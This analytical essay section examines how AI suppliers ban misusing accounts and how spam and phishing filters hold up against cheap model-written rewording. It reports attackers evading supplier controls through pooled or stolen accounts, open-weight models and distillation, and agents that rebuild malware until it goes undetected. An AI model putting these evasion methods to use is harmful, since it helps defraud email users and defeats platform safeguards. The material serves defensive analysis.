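The probability is about 1% after one such request and about 50% after three, if the requests are independent. They often aren't, because a debt collector may ask for payment reminders all day. If a scammer makes the three requests from three different accounts, the probability for each account stays at about 1%.

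### After a ban

Anthropic banned the 29 accounts used by the operator in Bangladesh. It expects the operator to try again, so it has built detection for the operation's habits. In other cases, the supplier learned what happened next. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one involving a user linked to Chinese law enforcement.

| Case | What the supplier did | What happened next |
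|---|---|---|
| Platform giving researchers covert access to Claude | Anthropic banned the linked accounts | The operator was back within days |
| Alibaba, copying Claude's abilities into its own models | Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fake accounts | Alibaba moved to a second set of accounts |
| Surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Anthropic banned the developer | The finished system kept running on a local model |
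| Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister | ChatGPT refused to help plan it | The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT |

The table can't show how often bans work, because users who give up and users who move to another model both disappear from the supplier's records.

Attackers who lose an account can return more easily because they can buy access. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a growing trade in anonymous access to premium models. Some services pool many accounts and resell access to them, and other software opens new accounts automatically, so losing one account matters less. Google saw two groups linked to China using or trying to use such tools. Pooling also weakens account monitoring because it mixes different customers' requests. One reseller that Anthropic found was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands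 of messages with Claude in a few days.

Some of the access on sale is stolen. An API key is a code that lets software use a paid account, and anyone who steals one can run up charges in the owner's name. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft sued ten foreign defendants in December 2024, accusing them of stealing customers' keys. The thieves also resold access. More recently, a French-speaking activist hacked political organisations for a month using only stolen keys. To the supplier, this activity appears to come from a legitimate customer, much like spam from a hijacked email account.

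Buyers get cheated too. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, passed its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their logins.

Closing accounts one at a time achieves little when replacements are ready. Google suggests that suppliers look for the network traces that resellers leave. Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a set of accounts so that it can ban them all at once.

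### Models without a supplier in the middle

People can run open-weight models on their own computers, so the developer doesn't receive their requests and has no account to close. Much of the academic evidence on evasion comes from such models, including the stories reworded by Llama 3.3, the malware variants in *LLMalMorph*, and the personalised phishing emails from Czybik and colleagues. Even perfect controls at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would not have changed these results.

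Developers also can't recall a model once people have copies. Llama 3.3 is two years old, so people will still be able to use it to reword short texts whatever suppliers do from now on. A model's refusals are unreliable too, as Becker and colleagues found with Mistral-Instruct.

Attackers use models of this kind. The Russian malware PROMPTSTEAL got its commands from one, and the Chinese user's status reports described a large online harassment and propaganda programme that ran AI models on its own computers. OpenAI knew about these models only because the user had asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

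Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, can also move abilities from a controlled model to an uncontrolled one. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 that it attributes to Alibaba, and says that Alibaba used the results in its Qwen models, some of which are open-weight. Copying a model's answers doesn't copy the monitoring around it, as Anthropic points out, though it competes with Alibaba and has an interest in making this argument.

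### What the controls still achieve

Many attackers evidently prefer commercial models. They buy fake accounts to use them, which they would have little reason to do if open-weight models were as good for every purpose. An underground service called Xanthorox advertised a custom AI that ran on its own servers, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relied on commercial products, including Gemini. The spam kit TheMailer reportedly connects to commercial chatbots as well. Google says that criminals struggle to build their own models. The preference for commercial models may be weaker than it looks, though, because suppliers mostly learn about the attackers who use their services.

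Bans also raise attackers' costs. The operator in Bangladesh produced at least 3,300 headlines, stories and image descriptions, or about 114 per account. If each account had cost £5 (an invented figure), that would add 4.4p to each text, 44 times the computing cost of rewording a short story. But in the earlier example, where each text also uses up a 50p identity, the cost of one success would rise only from 55p to 60p. If the supplier closed each account after ten texts, the cost of one success would rise to £1.10. Quick bans could therefore raise costs substantially for attackers who depend on commercial models, but free accounts and stolen keys reduce this effect.

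Suppliers also have some control over who can use their strongest models. Of the misuse Anthropic described in its report, only one case, of distillation, involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. That may be partly because Anthropic missed other cases, or because few people had access to some of these models. But two cases suggest that stronger safeguards had an effect. The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models.

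This protection matters little for rewording an email, which a weak model can do well. It should matter more for long tasks such as running a hacking campaign, but models below the top level can already do a good deal. A Russian espionage group used Claude agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the program until the product no longer detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

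This case goes further than PROMPTFLUX, whose author never got its self-rewriting to work. Anthropic says that attackers could in theory now get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. It published no figures on how often the rebuilt malware worked or how long it stayed undetected. Like other rewritten malware, it mainly threatens signatures and other static checks.

In this case, Anthropic could observe how the group made several versions of the malware, whereas an antivirus company might have found only the versions themselves. Anthropic shared what it learned with authorities and other companies. Some users reveal even more about themselves, such as a person working at a scam centre in Cambodia who gave "scammer" as their occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

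### How much goes unseen

The cases that model companies publish may not be typical, because people who tell a chatbot that they are scammers are presumably easier to catch than careful ones. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. Barracuda estimated that language models were writing at least half of the spam it detected. OpenAI may have banned many ordinary spammers without writing about them, but readers can't tell from its reports what share of spammers it caught.

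A rise in bans would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean more misuse, better detection, or the same people opening more accounts. OpenAI has also noticed attackers dividing their work among several companies' models, so each supplier may see only part of an operation. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a criminal group's tool for bypassing two-step login checks and was highly confident that a language model had helped to create it. Google didn't think the model was Gemini, so it probably couldn't learn from its own usage records how the group had made the tool.

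Suppliers also don't know what attackers would have achieved without a model. One of the Cambodian networks that OpenAI banned posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to fraud. It mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, which other software could have done. OpenAI's evidence of the victims' losses came largely from what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't verify it.

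In 2025, OpenAI said that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and gain no new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic is more worried and writes that individuals now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Neither company has compared similar attackers with and without a model. The disagreement may matter less for evading filters, because producing new variants faster is already a large part of the advantage there.

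Suppliers could better estimate how much misuse they miss by reviewing a random sample of requests, but sampling works less well for requests than for email. A reviewer can usually tell whether a delivered email is a scam, but a request to make a paragraph sound friendlier may not show how the paragraph will be used. Reviewers would need to follow whole accounts over time, which means reading much more of what honest customers write.

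## Which safeguards last when rewording is cheap

Bans and refusals can't stop people from rewording text with open-weight models, so filters will keep receiving reworded text. A safeguard's durability, meaning how long it keeps its measured performance once adversaries adapt to it, therefore matters as much as its accuracy today. One way to judge durability is to estimate how much effort or money an evader would need to defeat the safeguard again after the operator updates it.

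### The cycle of attack and response

Facebook's engineers were thinking along these lines in 2011. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, describe a system that was then making 25 billion checks a day. They divide each contest with an attacker into four phases:

- Attack: the campaign is running and the platform hasn't detected it.
- Detect: the platform has detected the campaign but is still preparing a response.
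- Defense: the response works, and the attacker hasn't noticed yet.
- Mutate: the attacker has noticed and is changing the campaign to get around the response.

The campaign does its damage during Attack and Detect, so the defender tries to shorten those phases and lengthen the other two. A language model shortens Mutate, at least when new wording is all the campaign needs. The durations in this table are invented:

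| Situation | Attack and Detect | Defense | Mutate | Share of the time the campaign works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker rewords by hand | 12 hours | 12 hours | 72 hours | 13% |
| Attacker rewords with a model | 12 hours | 12 hours | 1 hour | 48% |
| With a model, but the platform responds faster | 2 hours | 12 hours | 1 hour | 13% |
| With a model, but the platform hides its response | 12 hours | 72 hours | 1 hour | 14% |
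| With a model, but the attacker also needs new accounts | 12 hours | 12 hours | 72 hours | 13% |

The model almost quadruples how long the campaign works, and any one of the three countermeasures brings that time back down. The example somewhat favors the defender, though, because an evader with a cheap model can write the next hundred versions before sending the first, and then barely needs to pause.

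### Retraining

Retraining a classifier on recent examples mainly shortens the Detect phase. An evader then needs wording that the new examples don't cover, which may take only another round of rewording.

Published accuracy figures can make retraining look much more durable than that. *Phish-Master* (2025) reports a detector that caught 99.87% of phishing emails written by language models. The researchers trained three simple classifiers on word frequencies and tested them on several collections. The classifier that did best on machine-written phishing, a random forest, did worst on 100 real phishing emails from attacks on companies:

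| Classifier | Real company phishing caught | Legitimate emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 12% | 1.1% |
| Decision tree | 29% | 6.5% |
| Logistic regression | 48% | 12.0% |

In the earlier example of a million messages, a filter with the random forest's error rates would catch 1,200 of the 10,000 harmful messages and wrongly block about 10,700 legitimate ones.

The 99.87% is probably due in large part to how the team built the test. All the machine-written phishing came from the team's own method, and such text often repeats keywords, according to the paper. The legitimate emails came from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A classifier could do well by telling old office mail from recent machine-written text, without learning much about phishing. The paper is also inconsistent about the training data. Its detailed account lists only a public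 collection of fraud emails, but according to other passages the team also trained on machine-written phishing. If it did, the test partly measured whether the classifiers recognised phishing similar to what they were trained on.

Even a well-built fixed test set would overstate durability, because its messages don't change in response to the filter. Suppose a filter really misses only 0.13% of reworded messages, and each new version has the same independent chance of passing. An evader would need about 770 tries on average to get one through, which would cost 77p at a tenth of a penny each. The evader could then send the successful version to many people until somebody notices. If every try also used up a 50p account, the total would be about £385, or about 500 times as much to defeat a filter of the same accuracy. Real tries aren't independent. An evader who learns from failures needs fewer,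 while a message that has to contain an obvious giveaway may never pass.

An adaptive test begins after the filter is finished. Testers study how the filter works, build an attack specifically for it, and revise the attack when it fails. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for such tests, explains that running well-known attacks isn't enough because they were tuned to earlier defences and may fail against a new one due to problems an attacker could easily fix. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) report that many published defences have failed adaptive tests, including some whose designers had already tried to run one.

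An adaptive test can be too pessimistic about a real filter, since a spammer rarely knows how the filter works or gets unlimited free attempts. A fixed test is usually too optimistic. The filter's real durability should lie between the two results, depending mostly on what the evader can learn and how much effort and expense each attempt takes. For email, only fixed-test results exist. Afane and colleagues' retrained classifiers recovered most of their accuracy, but they were not tested against a second round of rewording aimed at them.

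Retraining is still worthwhile, because classifiers become less accurate without it and many spammers don't bother to adapt. Speed may matter more than quality. Stein and colleagues would rather accept a 2% false positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than wait until tomorrow for a 1% rate, when the attack affects 100,000.

### Language models as filters

A language model can judge what an email's sender wants the reader to do, which should be harder to disguise than the wording. A fraudster can reword a request for a password in many ways but still has to ask for it.

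The best-known result comes from Heiding and colleagues, who also tested defences in their click-rate experiment. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to rate how suspicious each of 381 emails was, from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 50, the model caught 97.25% of the phishing emails with no false positives.

However, only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate. With zero errors in 18, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 15%, which would mean nearly 150,000 blocked messages in the example of a million. The test therefore gives almost no information about false positives, which matter most to an email provider.

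The detection rate is more reliable because it is based on 363 phishing emails. Claude caught all 301 that models had written for the study and all nine written by human experts. Its ten misses were all among the 53 ordinary phishing emails from existing collections, which Heiding and colleagues had expected to be easy. OpenAI's GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the phishing emails overall and 2% of those Claude had written. It also wrongly flagged two of the 18 legitimate emails. An operator can't assume that a particular language model will filter well without testing it. None of the emails had been revised to get past either model, so these results, like *Phish-Master*'s, come from a fixed test.

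Claude's explanations for its suspicions often cited the sender's address, so it wasn't relying on wording alone. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2026) measured how much such information helps. Its benchmark, PhishFuzzer, starts with 3,300 emails labelled as phishing, spam or valid and adds six machine-written variants of each, for a total of 23,100. Two models sorted the emails twice, once from the subject and text alone and once with metadata (the sender, links and attachment names).

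| Model | Information | Phishing labelled as valid | Spam recognised | F1 for phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Text only | 1,190 | 25.1% | 0.893 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | With metadata | 882 | 19.1% | 0.917 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text only | 33 | 28.7% | 0.939 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With metadata | 13 | 24.7% | 0.958 |

Metadata helped both models detect phishing and reduced the number of valid emails that Gemini mistook for phishing from 398 to 215. If about a third of the emails were valid, Gemini's error rate on them fell from roughly 5% to 3%. But both models got worse at recognising spam and labelled most of it as valid. This matters less than it sounds, because people disagree about whether an unwanted conference invitation is spam.

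The benefit of metadata may partly reflect how the dataset was built. The older public emails lacked full links and attachment names, so Toth and colleagues had a language model fill them in. Their rules allowed only invented or look-alike domains in phishing emails, while spam and valid emails could have genuine company domains. Real phishers can also send links through legitimate services, as the loan campaign did.

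Qwen was less accurate on the reworded variants than on the originals, while Gemini did as well or up to two points better. Gemini's result is encouraging for filters built on stronger models, but the variants weren't designed to evade anything. When Jian and colleagues let an evader respond to the moderator's decisions, even the best models missed about 73% of harmful posts. An evader may therefore need only more tries and some feedback to defeat a language model used as a filter.

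Running costs also limit the use of language models to screen email. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs $3.36 with GPT-5, $4.17 with Gemini 3 Pro and $8.94 with Claude Opus. They also calculate how common phishing must be for a model to prevent more in losses than it costs to run. Phishing has to make up at least 0.69% of email for GPT-5 and 2.56% for Gemini if few clicks lead to a loss, but only 0.05% and 0.19% if many do.

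Screening email with a language model has become cheaper. If GPT-6 Luna used as many tokens as GPT-5, screening 1,000 emails with it would cost about $0.18, though it might not detect phishing as well. The defender still has to pay to screen every message, while the evader pays to reword only the harmful ones. If 1% of messages are harmful, the defender would spend 34 cents with GPT-5, or about 2 cents with Luna, for each harmful message that arrives. The evader would spend around a tenth of a cent to reword it.

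Operators can cut this cost by filtering in several tiers. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Pohl and colleagues, 2011) describes an advertising filter that combined automated and semi-automated checks because both misses and false positives had serious consequences. If a cheap classifier settled 98% of a million emails and passed the 20,000 it could not classify confidently to GPT-5, the bill would fall from $3,360 to $67. But a reworded scam that the classifier confidently scored as legitimate would never reach GPT-5.

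The harm from errors doesn't fall in the same way. A false positive rate of 3%, about what Gemini achieved with metadata, would affect nearly 30,000 of the 990,000 legitimate messages in the example. Most providers would find that unacceptable unless the filter only added a warning.

### Signals that rewording leaves alone

Designers usually choose a classifier's features by how much they improve accuracy. Stein and colleagues argue that designers should also consider how hard each feature is for an attacker to change. In an invented example, a text feature catches 99% of a campaign for two days, then 60% for the next 58 days after the attacker rewords it. A feature based on network addresses catches 95% for all 60 days. The text feature looks better at launch but averages 61% over the full period.

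When Facebook filtered phishing messages by their predictable subject lines, the phishers added punctuation and images to disguise the text. Facebook then used network addresses and users' spam reports, so the phishers had to acquire botnets and networks of relay computers to continue. They eventually did, so network addresses weren't a permanent solution either, but they were much more expensive to change than a subject line.

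**Sender authentication.** A domain's owner can publish a list of servers allowed to send its mail (SPF) and attach a cryptographic signature to each message (DKIM). Rewording a message doesn't help a fraudster forge a bank's signature. But the fraudster can register a new domain and authenticate mail from it, because authentication confirms which domain sent a message, not whether its owner is honest.

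Heiding and colleagues put the price of a new domain at about $1. Spread over the emails it can send before filters block it, that is roughly one cent per email. They also estimate what a phishing email earns:

revenue per delivered email = payoff × click rate × share of clicks that lead to a payoff

With a payoff of $136, a click rate of 54% and the lowest estimated conversion rate, 0.6%, a delivered email earns 44 cents on average. Filters would have to block each domain after two or three emails for the cost of the domain to cancel out that revenue. At the 10.4% click rate that Czybik and colleagues found, an email earns 8.5 cents, and blocking each domain after about 12 emails would be enough. These figures are rough because the payoff is an industry estimate and the conversion rate comes from ordinary online marketing, but they suggest that domain costs can deter bulk phishing more easily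 than carefully targeted phishing.

**Account age and volume limits.** A language model can't make an account older. Stein and colleagues found that fake accounts were younger on average than real ones, because the platform kept closing them, and that they had few trusted connections to spread anything through. Closing fake accounts early reduces how much it makes sense for attackers to spend on them.

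Volume limits force an evader to buy more accounts. If each account may send 50 messages a day, sending 100,000 in a day takes 2,000 accounts, which cost £1,000 at 50p each. Lowering the limit to ten raises the cost to £5,000. But a new charity would then need 50 days instead of ten to write to its 500 members. Limits that loosen as an account ages protect established users and put most of the burden on newcomers.

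Platforms can check where someone logs in from, how quickly they act and whom they contact. Banks can check where money goes, and a fraudster who rewords a scam still needs an account to receive the proceeds. But payment evidence arrives late, sometimes after the victim has paid, and it doesn't exist for most harassment and propaganda.

Hijacked accounts weaken all these signals. They have a long history, genuine contacts and valid authentication, so attackers value them more than fake accounts and use them more carefully, according to Stein and colleagues. When malware runs on the victim's own computer, even the network address is the victim's. *Phish-Master* reported that 99 of 100 machine-written phishing emails reached their recipients, but the researchers sent them through a trusted account inside the organisation, so the test was at least as much about the account as about the wording.

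Facebook's most effective response to malware combined a simple message classifier with reports from recipients. If a user sent many messages that the classifier rated as doubtful, and friends marked them as spam, the user's computer was probably infected. Attackers tried to manipulate the reports too, so Facebook limited how many each person could make and gave more weight to reliable reporters.

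Detecting unusual behaviour reduces privacy, because a company has to record what everybody usually does, including the great majority who do nothing wrong. People with unusual but innocent habits, such as frequent travellers, are also more likely to set off an alarm. The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* raises a related objection to having AI models judge whether users mean harm. A model would need a lot of personal information to do this well, and that information would then be at risk of theft.

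### Hiding how the filter responds

An evader who receives an exact score after each attempt can improve quickly. Hiding the score in the story-rewording experiment would have raised the cost of a success by about two-thirds, by the earlier estimate. Platforms can go further and hide that they have responded at all. In an example from Stein and colleagues, the platform hides a suspected phishing account's messages from everyone except the attacker, who keeps sending useless messages. This lengthens the Defense phase.

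Delaying enforcement also makes it harder for evaders to learn what triggered it. A platform that closes an account the moment it sends a forbidden message shows the evader which message was responsible. If the platform instead waits a week and closes the account along with hundreds of others, the evader has to guess which of those accounts' actions led to the closures. The delay is harmful if the messages keep reaching people in the meantime, so it makes most sense when the platform quietly withholds them.

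Neither measure fully solves the problem, because evaders can set up their own accounts to check whether their messages arrive. This is harder than reading a score, and these accounts may expose the evader. Secrecy probably helps mainly because evaders need more time and more accounts to get each piece of information.

In one respect, secrecy hurts honest users more than spammers, because honest users don't expect to be filtered and may never think to check. If a platform hides someone's posts by mistake, that person may conclude that nobody is interested. A small business may lose customers without learning that its emails went to spam. Neither can appeal a decision they don't know about. In the example of a million messages, even a 0.1% false positive rate produces 990 such cases.

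Without appeals, the operator also loses a cheap source of corrected labels, so a filter can keep making the same mistake for months while its published error rate looks fine.

A reasonable compromise is for the platform to tell people that it has restricted them, give a general reason and offer a human review, but keep the score and the exact trigger secret. Spammers would still learn when they had been caught, but not exactly what triggered the restriction. Full secrecy is easier to justify for a week-old account that sends thousands of near-identical messages than for a political post or someone's bank account, where a mistake does much more damage.

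### Who gains from cheap variation

Easy rewording can help attackers who need only one success, such as a single stolen password. Suppose a filter misses 1% of phishing emails. If an attacker sends a company 100 copies of the same email, the filter will probably block them all. If the attacker instead sends 100 different emails, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

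Heiding and colleagues add that attackers may benefit sooner because they can adopt a new tool at once, while organisations need to change their systems and policies and persuade staff to trust the result. Attackers can also test and refine their emails quickly. The researchers estimate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Building the system would cost about $16,000, which an attacker could recover from 2,832 targets if many clicks make money, or from 45,860 if few do. The researchers caution that such profits may not last once people adapt.

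The opposing case is that defenders have information no attacker has. Stein and colleagues point to reports from users and knowledge of what is normal across the platform. For example, the platform can see that a thousand accounts opened last week all link to the same new site, while a recipient sees only one odd message. Defenders can also use the same language models as attackers, and can act on delivery and payment as well as on text.

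Which of the two arguments holds depends on whether the varied messages share anything a defender can trace. Of the 100 different emails, the filter will catch about 99. If they all link to one domain, the first one caught can expose the rest, including any that have already arrived. The attacker then needs every early message to get through, rather than just one. If each email has its own sender, link and account, catching 99 may not help the defender find the hundredth, but the attacker has had to pay for 100 senders, links and accounts.

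An imperfect filter can also deter some campaigns by making them unprofitable. In Heiding and colleagues' low estimate, a delivered email earns 44 cents, so a filter that stopped 90% of emails would reduce revenue to 4.4 cents per email sent. That is less than the five cents they allow for computing and domains. At their middle estimate, the attacker would still make money.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI helps defenders because they can search their own systems for weaknesses and fix them before attackers find them. This is convincing for software, where a repaired flaw stays repaired for everyone who installs the update. It is less convincing for text filters, because a retrained classifier blocks one group of phrasings and a language model can easily produce others. AI is therefore likely to help defenders more with linking accounts or spotting unusual payments than with judging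 text.

Easy rewording seems to favour attackers wherever a filter has little except text to go on, as with short reviews or comments from established accounts. It favours them much less in bulk email, where sending many messages leaves traces. The hardest case is probably a fraudster with one hijacked account and one well-chosen target, although this kind of fraud existed before language models.

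### Limiting the damage

If some abuse will always get through, societies can also prepare for it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on training models to behave or on keeping them from people who would misuse them. They favour a broad set of defences and call resilience "the most neglected component today". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued for this approach earlier, noting that many proposals focused on what AI systems could do and who could use them.

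Resilience here means the capacity to deal with harm. *AI as Normal Technology* says this involves making harm less likely after a sudden change, such as the release of a powerful open-weight model, and less severe when it still happens. For phishing, the essay recommends email filters, browser warnings, operating-system protections and staff training. But Heiding and colleagues say training is unlikely to offer enough protection, because people forget it and the material soon goes out of date.

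The total loss is the number of people who act on a message, from the earlier formula, times the average loss per victim. A language model may increase the number of victims. Resilience measures mostly reduce the loss for each, and an evader can't undo them by changing the text. If rewording doubles the share of scams that get past filters, but banks recover half of the stolen money, the total loss stays the same. A company can also limit what one stolen password gives access to, or keep backups so that ransomware does less damage.

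So far this is more an argument than a tested policy. Kapoor and colleagues were announcing a research programme and didn't report how much any particular measure reduces losses. Some measures also inconvenience other people. A bank that holds unusual transfers for a day will stop some fraud but also delay some house purchases. Recovery helps much less against harassment than against fraud, because a threat has done its harm once the target has read it.
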